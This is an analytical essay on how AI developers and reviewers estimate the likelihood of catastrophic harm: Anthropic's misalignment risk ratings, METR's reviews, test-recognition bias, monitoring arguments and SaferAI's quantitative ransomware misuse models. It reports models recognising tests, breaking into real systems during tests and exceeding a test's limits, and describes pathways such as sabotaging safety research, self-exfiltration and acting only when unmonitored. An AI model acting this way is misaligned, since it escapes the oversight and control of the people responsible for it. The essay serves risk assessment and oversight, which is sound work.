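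This is plausible, because an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in real use. Recognising a test can therefore bias the misbehaviour rate in either direction, so a developer can't correct for it just by adding a margin.

The bias is also hard to measure. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test. They acknowledge that this is far from ruling out recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

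More trials do not solve this problem. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 of 1,000 clean trials are informative, and the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate in real use is 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, even three million clean trials put no upper bound on that rate. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues have the same weakness, because they extrapolate from the behaviour recorded in tests.

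Replayed conversations are less easily recognised as tests, because they contain few of the oddities that give an invented scenario away. Simulated tools may reintroduce some of these, for example if a supposedly busy company's files all date from the same afternoon.

Outsiders may soon know more about how well such tests work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which the research group's staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can compare test results with real use for behaviour common enough to count, such as cheating on programming tasks. For a behaviour that might occur once in a hundred million uses, there may be no real cases to compare with the test results.

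## What rules require and published reports say about likelihood

Most rules for frontier AI developers define risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, but they rarely require a developer to state the likelihood in a form that anyone could check.

### How the rules define risk

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards, has almost the same definition. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including beneficial effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* prefers Guide 51 for frontier AI because its main aim is to protect people.

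The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, including the duty to assess the risk of large-scale harm, apply only to models with "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done. Under the code, a developer gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records, and tests the model. The developer then works out how the model could cause harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate may be a number, a range or a phrase such as "unlikely".

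Under the code, developers decide whether a risk is acceptable using risk tiers. They must define these tiers by what a model can do, and may add propensities or risk estimates. A developer could therefore estimate a likelihood, as the code requires, and then accept or reject the risk using a tier that leaves the estimate out.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law sets numerical thresholds for severity but does not specify how probable a "material" risk has to be.

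| Rule | Does it ask for a likelihood? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as part of risk, in no particular form | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, in numbers or words | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, for each impact the organisation identifies, by any method | Voluntary |
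| NIST's guidance on misuse of AI models | It asks developers to describe who might misuse a model and how, and to assess the risk | Voluntary, with a second draft in January 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management | Yes, where applicable, in numbers or words | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | No, it asks for capability thresholds and summaries of risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |

None of these rules requires a number, so a developer can usually comply with a rating such as "low". Another difficulty is that ISO/IEC 23894 was written for narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task, whose uses are easier to list.

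A developer can also break SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that fines run up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This probably gives developers little reason to promise a likelihood estimate, because they could be fined for failing to produce one. The same assessment scored the twelve published frameworks in four areas. A company that adopted the best commitment from any framework on each point would score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four, compared with 75% for governance.

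### How Anthropic calculates misalignment risk

On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes further than these rules require. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, reproduces its argument. Anthropic defines the risk as all the catastrophic harm that it should expect from misaligned computations in its models after safeguards have done their work. It considers three kinds of misalignment: the known kind, an unknown and severe kind that would affect a model's behaviour over a broad range of inputs (pervasive), and an unknown and severe kind that only particular circumstances would trigger (context-dependent). For each kind:

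**Risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented**

This approach separates the chance of misbehaviour, the harm and the strength of the safeguards, then multiplies them, as the FAIR Institute wanted NIST to do. Anthropic also names the model itself as the source of the threat and lists eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, hide a flaw in code for a later model to use, or copy itself to outside computers.

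Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Under this definition, a misaligned computation might never cause harm, so finding one is not the same as predicting harm.

Anthropic's ratings are in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
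|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with chance | Low |

Ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied, because readers can reasonably assign different numbers to them. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and suppose that safeguards would prevent half the harm, which leaves an expected harm of 2.5% of a catastrophe. Another might take it to mean 0.1% and suppose that safeguards would prevent 70%, which leaves 0.03%. These two estimates differ by a factor of more than 80.

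The overall rating has a different problem, because it combines the size of the risk with Anthropic's confidence in its estimate. Anthropic reasons that its claims imply a very low risk, but it rates the risk "low" because it has become less certain. This caution is sensible, but a reader who compares the rating with February's "very low" cannot tell whether the estimated risk or Anthropic's confidence changed.

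Mowshowitz points out that the overall rating could not have been "very low" in any case, because the total risk can't be lower than the risk from any one source. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, in which a person or another model tampers with training, as "low".

He also doubts whether the eight pathways are enough. Anthropic chose the pathways and then explained why it had dealt with each one, so they are a poor sample of what might surprise it. They would be better evidence if Anthropic had built its defences without knowing which pathways it would be judged on. The section also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, such as careless code. NIST counts mistakes and failures as threat sources alongside attackers, so a reader who wants the likelihood of catastrophic harm from the model, whatever the cause, has to add an allowance for these to Anthropic's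 figure.

### The evidence behind each claim

System cards deal with likelihood more briefly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic published a card for their successors in November. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that card describes alignment risk as a change from earlier work, so any gaps in the earlier argument probably remain.

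METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside an AI developer could start running without permission or control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The table sorts the main claims by the evidence for them. "None" means the claim itself gives no threat source or time period.

| Document | Claim | What the evidence concerns | Threat source | Time frame |
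|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" | Capability | The model | None |
| Anthropic, August | "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" | Propensity and severity | The model | None |
| Anthropic, August | "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" | Propensity | The model | None |
| Anthropic, August | Harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | Susceptibility | The model | None |
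| Anthropic, August | "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low" | Susceptibility, and attackers' motives | People or models that tamper with training | None |
| Anthropic, September | The model could help "synthesize a known weapon" | Capability | Someone with a basic technical background | None |
| Anthropic, September | The risk from automated research is "low" | Capability and the pace of progress | None | None |
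| Anthropic, September | Alignment risk is "low rather than very low" | Propensity, from incidents in tests | The model | None |
| Anthropic, September | No evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", in the part on cybersecurity | Susceptibility | None | None |
| OpenAI, August, as Axios reported it | It "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Capability | None | None |
| METR, May | Agents' "means", "motive" and "opportunity" | Capability, propensity and circumstances | AI agents inside the company | 16 February to 16 March 2026 |

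Only Anthropic's claim about deliberately engineered misalignment uses anything like threat frequency, and its evidence is an argument that few people would want to engineer misalignment.

The September card makes a small wording mistake about weapons. Anthropic introduces this part as a test of the model's "overall level of risk in several areas". The summary gives a level of risk for automated research and for alignment, but only a level of capability for chemical and biological weapons. It says the model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Anthropic holds that second judgement "with some uncertainty". A reader might mistake the level of capability for a level of risk.

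The claim about automated research is better reasoned than it looks. Anthropic infers that the risk is low because the model remains well below the company's own researchers in capability. That inference is sound as long as the tests would reveal the capability if the model had it, but they have become less able to do so. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably on its own. It based this judgment partly on the model's mistakes in an open-ended research task and partly on information from Anthropic, and it explained which evidence was missing.

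In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also distinguished capability from risk. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before catastrophe becomes likely. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's argument in the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from automated research.

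OpenAI's statement about Astra concerns capability alone. The decision to act on it was not a mistake, because the company said openly that it was assuming the worst, as NIST asks organisations to do. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly defines a critical capability level as one at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. This definition describes a condition and does not estimate how often anyone would exploit it.

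*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, from backlist, quotes METR's explanation of its three headings. "Means" covers the harmful actions that agents could take, which corresponds to capability, and "motive" covers why they might try, which corresponds to propensity. The third heading covers the circumstances in which an agent could act. Since the assessment also covers a stated month, it contains most of what ISO and NIST ask for, though a month of observation provides little evidence about an event that might happen once in ten years.

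### Incidents, and what to divide them by

Anthropic raised its alignment rating partly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are the nearest thing in these documents to a record of harm. The published counts give very different impressions:

| What happened | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into real outside systems, first search | 3 | About 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible | 1 in 47,000 |
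| The same, wider search | 4 | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a test and affected real people or organisations | 9 | 43 test runs by Britain's AISI | 21% |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those tests, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had connected them to the real internet. The last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In that test, AISI deliberately allowed internet access and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data. All of the tests ran without the safeguards that ship with the public models.

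Each share is correct, but none is the likelihood of an incident next year. The 21% applies to a model doing a hacking task with an open connection. The 1 in 120 million is so small mainly because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

The searches also show that a count of incidents depends on how thoroughly someone looks. Nobody noticed the first three until Anthropic went back through old transcripts, as Mowshowitz complains. That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. For the wider search, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is reassuring, although the reviewer was from the same model family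 as the models under review.

Anthropic has evidence about exposure in the case of biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters that should block help with such weapons did not run on those chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. This shows that Anthropic's susceptibility was higher than it had believed. It doesn't show how many of the contractors, if any, wanted a weapon, and contractors may be less likely than the general public to want one. The Next Web calls this the most serious thing in the document, which may be right as a judgement about safeguards, but the 133 million figure measures opportunities for misuse rather than attempts.

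Anthropic studies real attackers in a separate publication, its September threat report (Anthropic, 2026), which describes groups that abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The report uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm these groups caused with AI than they would have caused without it. This evidence about actual groups is what the risk claims most lack, though a collection of cases does not give a rate.

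### "Low" in the press

Two accounts of the August document contain wording errors, in opposite directions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated a "very low" chance of its models causing the harm. Anthropic rated the risk, not the chance, and its definition of risk includes how bad the harm would be. SiliconANGLE also describes misalignment as covering smaller hazards, but the section is about catastrophes.

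*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security professionals, states that two of the threat models "moved up in severity". The risk rose between February and August, partly because Anthropic was less sure of its safeguards and its models, but a catastrophe would be no worse.

Anthropic's wording makes the first mistake easy. The September card uses the phrase "the risk of catastrophic harm", and in ordinary English the risk of something is the chance that it will happen. Giving the likelihood and the severity separately would have left less room for either reading.

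### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In October, three METR researchers examined whether Anthropic's argument supported its rating (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made only small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

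Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

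A reader might think that this verdict contradicts itself. It doesn't, because the two halves concern different factors in Anthropic's formula:

- **The chance that misalignment occurs.** The evidence is mostly from tests of behaviour and from experience with earlier models. Jurkovic and colleagues found it far from adequate.
- **The harm if it occurs.** The evidence is that the models are not yet able to do most of what a catastrophe would require. For the reviewers this carried the most weight.
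- **The share not prevented.** The evidence is about monitoring, and the unpublished examples weakened it.

A likelihood calculated as a product can be low because of a single factor. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model makes a serious attempt at one of the eight pathways, and a 0.5% chance that such an attempt ends in catastrophe. The likelihood of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If the next model is just as likely to try but succeeds 10% of the time, the likelihood rises to 2%, twenty times as high, even though tests of the model's behaviour would show no change. An estimate that is low because of limited capability therefore needs a date, since it no longer holds once a more capable model arrives.

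Assessments of the other factors also depend on capability. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the methods Anthropic uses to observe and correct them. If so, the absence of alarming behaviour in tests is good evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if the models do have these capabilities.

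To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that, before testing, there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that a harmless model always passes. If the tests catch nine in ten misaligned models, a model that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned models can hide and the tests catch only three in ten, the same test result leaves about a 3.6% chance, or seven times as high. Mowshowitz likewise argues that a model's ability to recognise tests matters much more if the model is dangerous in the first place.

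The reverse mistake is to infer from clean tests that there is no weakness. Anthropic does not make this mistake outright, since it lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. But "very unlikely" is a confident phrase for a conclusion that depends so heavily on tests that may not be able to detect the problem.

Anthropic's argument about monitoring is that a misaligned model would probably have to act many times to do serious harm, and the company needs to catch it only once. If monitoring catches one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in 20 is about 99%. If a single attempt is enough, the chance is 20%. If the model can tell when nobody is watching and acts only then, the chance may be close to zero. The argument is therefore strong for slow sabotage, such as doing poor work on safety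 research for months, and weak for a single decisive act. Anthropic does treat irreversible threats separately, but Mowshowitz was not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself to outside computers.

METR accepted the "low" rating as a best guess but criticised the confidence behind it. That confidence is a separate question from the rating itself, and often the more useful one for a decision. METR's standard could fairly be called too high only if it had rejected the rating on the ground that no test can rule out misalignment.

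METR's agreement is also weaker evidence than it might appear. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's own document, so they checked the reasoning but did not repeat any measurements. Anthropic could also veto the review, and the public would never have seen a review it blocked. METR had much more access for the November review of automated research. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed.

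### Two claims rewritten

The remedies from ISO and NIST are separate words for weakness and likelihood, a named scenario and source, a time frame, and conditional estimates kept apart from unconditional ones. Applied to the September card's claim about weapons, they might produce this:

> Of the people with basic technical training who try to make a known chemical or biological weapon, **A**% succeed without AI, and **B**% would succeed with our model if nothing blocked their requests. The safeguards on Fable 5.1 stop **C**% of attempts to get this help. We expect **D** such people to try in the twelve months from 1 September 2026. We therefore expect **E** successful attacks, compared with **F** if we had not released the model.

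| Figure | What Anthropic's claim provides |
|---|---|
| A and B | A judgement that B is meaningfully higher than A, without the size of either |
| C | No rate, only a statement that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 |
| D | Nothing |
| E and F | Nothing, since both depend on D |

The original sentence specifies the threat source, someone with a basic technical background, which most claims don't do. But the claim would need at least two values for C and D, because Anthropic released the model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, while only a small group of vetted users can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones. The vetted users are probably much less likely to attempt misuse but much more likely to get an answer if they do, and a single figure for "misuse" would hide both differences.

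The other claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low":

> There is a **G**% chance that Mythos 5 or Model 2, our most capable internal model, will seriously attempt one of the eight pathways inside Anthropic between 15 July 2026 and 15 January 2027. If one does, there is an **H**% chance that it is able to complete the attempt and a **J**% chance that our safeguards do not stop it in time. Our best estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe is therefore **K**%, and we are 90% confident that it is below **L**%. In February our best estimate was **M**%.

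Anthropic has some evidence for three of the figures. Its capability tests bear on H, and METR found this the most persuasive part. The document also evaluates Anthropic's monitoring, which bears on J. The behaviour tests and the incidents bear on G, but they give rates only for particular circumstances, and someone still has to estimate how often those circumstances will arise between July and January. H and J must also both refer to the kind of attempt the model would actually make, because a model that waits for a gap in the monitoring changes both figures.

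The published change from "very low" to "low" could mean at least two things, and K, L and M would show which is right. Suppose K was 0.1% in both February and August, while L rose from 1% to 5%. Anthropic would then have learned that it knew less than it thought, and the obvious response would be better measurement. If K had instead risen from 0.1% to 2%, the models would have become more dangerous, and the obvious response would be to restrict them.

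Several of these figures would be guesses that look more precise than they are, as Anthropic could object, but L is there to show that. A company that can only say "about 0.1%, but possibly as much as 5%" still tells readers how uncertain its estimate is, which "low" conceals. Readers could also compare that estimate with the next one, and it would satisfy the EU's code as well as a word does.

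## Estimating how likely misuse is

Developers' claims about misuse rarely include how many people will try it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to estimate that number and the harm that would follow. The procedure, which their organisation, SaferAI, developed mainly on cyberattacks, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method.
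2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that must succeed, and the harm if they all do.
3. Estimate these figures for attackers without AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as benchmark tasks, that bear on each figure.
5. Ask experts how the figure would change if attackers had a model that could do those tasks.
6. Combine the estimates, keeping the experts' uncertainty in the result.

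For each scenario:

**Expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success**

The first two factors multiply to give FAIR's threat event frequency, and the third is its susceptibility.

### Ransomware against small companies

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the scenario they document most fully, a group of about ten professional criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. These are the estimates without AI:

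| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given only for each step |
| Ransom per success, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

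Multiplying the most likely values gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year.

To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks using rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Some of these shares are little better than guesses. Published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft ranged from 30% to 96%, partly because the surveys counted different things. If Murray and colleagues had used 90% instead of 40% for the share that steal and encrypt data, they would have estimated about 21 groups, and the estimated harm would have doubled.

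The estimate of 200 attempts a year is based on three rough calculations. The first, which was given the most weight, used the hours that a group of ten can work and gave 150. The second used records of past victims and gave 350. The third used the income needed to keep a group together and gave 400.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each of nine steps, from getting into the network (60%) and running malicious code there (50%) to encrypting the files (80%). Each step succeeds at least half the time, but only about one attempt in sixteen gets through all nine. A model that raised the chance of success at the least likely step alone from 50% to 75% would increase the number of successful attacks by half.

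Real ransom payments provide a check on the model's total. In the model, the ten groups together collect about $20 million a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much per person, the total would be about $600 million. The company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. This supports the total somewhat but not the individual inputs, because twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total. Victim records don't settle the inputs either. Records for the ransomware service LockBit suggest about three victims a year per affiliate. The model's inputs imply 13 a year for a group of ten people, whereas the LockBit figure would mean about three if an affiliate is a gang and about 30 if an affiliate is one person.

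### From benchmark tasks to probabilities

SaferAI first tried out the expert step in a two-hour workshop. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of an attack on a large company, in which the attacker makes malware and gets it to work on the company's systems. They told the experts that a criminal group without AI succeeds 25% of the time, a figure from professional forecasters.

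The experts then considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles. The easiest had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes to solve, and the hardest five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it with fellow experts and revised it, all within 15 minutes. The estimates were 30% to 35% for the leading models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest task. Today's models are much stronger, so the second range is probably more relevant.

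The range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest task, the three remaining experts in one group gave 55% to 60%, and the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought that puzzles are neat and isolated while real malware work is messy, and that using a model well is itself a rare skill. If the other steps stayed the same, 33% would mean about a third more successful attacks than without AI, and 60% would mean 2.4 times as many. A more accurate benchmark score would not have resolved the disagreement, because the experts already agreed about what the model could do and differed only on what that implied.

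For the full ransomware scenario, SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine took part. Each made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Every estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts did this twice, and in the discussion between rounds they raised considerations that no benchmark covers. Some argued that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation is being accepted by the people who run it, since LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others doubted that groups would want to make many more attacks even if AI made them quicker, because more attacks attract more police attention.

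Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts were therefore least reliable on the number of attempts, and tests of AI models provide almost no evidence about that number either.

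### What the model produced

These are the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets:

| Factor | With the best models of autumn 2025 | With a model that can do all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
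| Harm per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The earlier figures of $102 million and 6.4% come from multiplying the most likely values, while $103 million and 1.6% are the most likely results of a simulation. When some inputs have a small chance of being far from their usual value, the two methods give different answers even if nothing else has changed. Comparing these figures therefore can't show whether AI made attacks harder or made no difference. Murray and colleagues compared averages calculated in the same way and found that the AI of autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

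Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the apparent fall in risk came from their overconfidence. They gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

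The range for the ransomware scenario in autumn 2025 is also wide, with an upper end about 200 times the lower end. It covers uncertainty about the average yearly harm, so the harm in any one year could fall outside it. The paper calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It describes the models as more useful for comparisons, such as comparing how much AI helps with different steps of an attack.

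Two simplifying assumptions raise the model's estimates: attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards, and defenders do not improve their methods in response. The paper justifies the first by pointing out that people still get past developers' safeguards, and it suggests adding a factor for the chance of getting access. Attack success rates like those CAISI measures could supply part of that factor.

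### Borrowing from nuclear and aerospace engineering

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long estimated the likelihood of accidents too rare to count. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, uses two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree starts from one failure and follows what could happen next. Engineers put a probability on each branch, and regulators can compare the result with a limit. In the United States, for example, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

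Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), adapt this approach in three parts. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace the paths from each hazard to harm in both directions, and record their uncertainty and reasoning. A workbook guides them through the process. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is:

**P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)**

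The formula separates capability, attempts and success, but it can be misused to understate likelihood when there are many attempts. If someone is certain to misuse a model, and each attempt has a 1% chance of causing harm, an assessor might enter 100% and 1% and get a likelihood of 1%. With 200 independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. The last factor has to be the chance that at least one of the year's attempts succeeds, so the assessor still has to estimate the number of attempts. SaferAI's method includes that number explicitly.

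Wisakanto and colleagues ask for less precision than SaferAI. Assessors place each likelihood on a scale whose bands span orders of magnitude. They then combine the band with a severity level in a ten-level matrix. Experts who can't agree on whether a likelihood is 0.02% or 0.08% may still agree on the band. But a safeguard that cuts the likelihood from 0.08% to 0.04% might appear to have no effect.

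Their systematic search for hazards fills a gap in SaferAI's approach, which favours past attacks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Even a careful estimate for nine scenarios leaves out the harm from any others that nobody thought of.

### What incident data can supply

Real incidents are the obvious source for the number of attempts, but the available counts measure different things:

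| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports of misuse | Detections on the developer's own service, whether or not the attack worked | Misuse that nobody noticed, and use of downloaded models |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, November 2026 | Attacks it had seen, so detections that may include failures and successes | The size of the rise |
| Japan's privacy regulator, October 2026 | Reported breaches, so successes that the victims noticed | Failed attempts, and which breaches involved AI |

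Anthropic's September threat report is an example of the first kind. More detections could mean more misuse or better monitoring, and a group that switches to a downloaded model disappears from the developer's records even though it is still misusing AI. Rodriguez and colleagues used a broader collection, held by Google, to study more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. This is closer to a count of attempts, but it still includes only those that someone detected. Murray and colleagues judged AI incident reports too scarce to support a robust model on their own.

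CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the British agency reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This is good evidence that such attacks are increasing, but it doesn't give a figure an analyst could use in a formula. The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is evidence about susceptibility, and it suggests that the same rise in attempts would harm careless organisations much more than careful ones.

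Japan's figures are more precise. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) states that the regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was nearly eight times as high, or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate them from the rest. It also does not show whether attackers made more attempts, succeeded in a larger share of them, or both. The difference matters to defenders because a higher success rate suggests that existing defences have stopped working, while more attempts at the old rate suggest only that there are more attacks to defend against. Some attackers who used AI would also have broken in without it, so even a perfect count of AI-assisted breaches would overstate the harm that AI added.

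Estimates also depend on what counts as an attack. One source that Murray and colleagues consulted reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Spread over 3,000 criminals, that is more than 160,000 each, or about 450 a day. The source had probably counted every malicious email or every scan for weak computers. SaferAI estimated 200 attempts a year for a group of ten because it counted an attempt only when a group tried to exploit a flaw it had already found at a particular company. An analyst who multiplied the 493 million attempts by the success rate for SaferAI's narrower category would predict more than 30 million successful attacks.

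### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that nobody can check an estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened. Unlike FIRST's forecasts for software flaws, or even SaferAI's ransomware total, a model of AI-assisted biological attacks has no record to compare with. Still, if a certain kind of attack has not happened in 30 years, the 95% upper bound on its past rate is about one attack every ten years. But this bound is loose, and it describes a world without the new AI model. Analysts also cannot simply multiply the number of past attempts, because if no group has ever tried an attack, a tenfold increase is still zero. They have to use judgement to estimate how many groups would start trying.

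Splitting the scenario into steps answers part of this objection. Uplift studies can test some of the steps and attack tests can test the safeguards, so less of the estimate depends on judgement. Researchers can forecast rare misbehaviour by models better than misuse by terrorists, because they can sample a model's answers as often as they like but cannot sample the behaviour of would-be terrorists.

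A second objection is that attackers respond to their chances of success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although better odds should attract more people. Cox criticised formulas for terrorism over the same kind of correlation. In the ransomware scenario, if AI doubled the chance of success, an analyst who kept the number of groups at ten would expect 256 successful attacks a year instead of 128. If the better odds also drew in ten more groups, there would be 512 successful attacks. The same problem arises when defences improve. Re-estimating the number of attackers each time would solve it, but the experts would then have to predict attackers' decisions as well as their skills.

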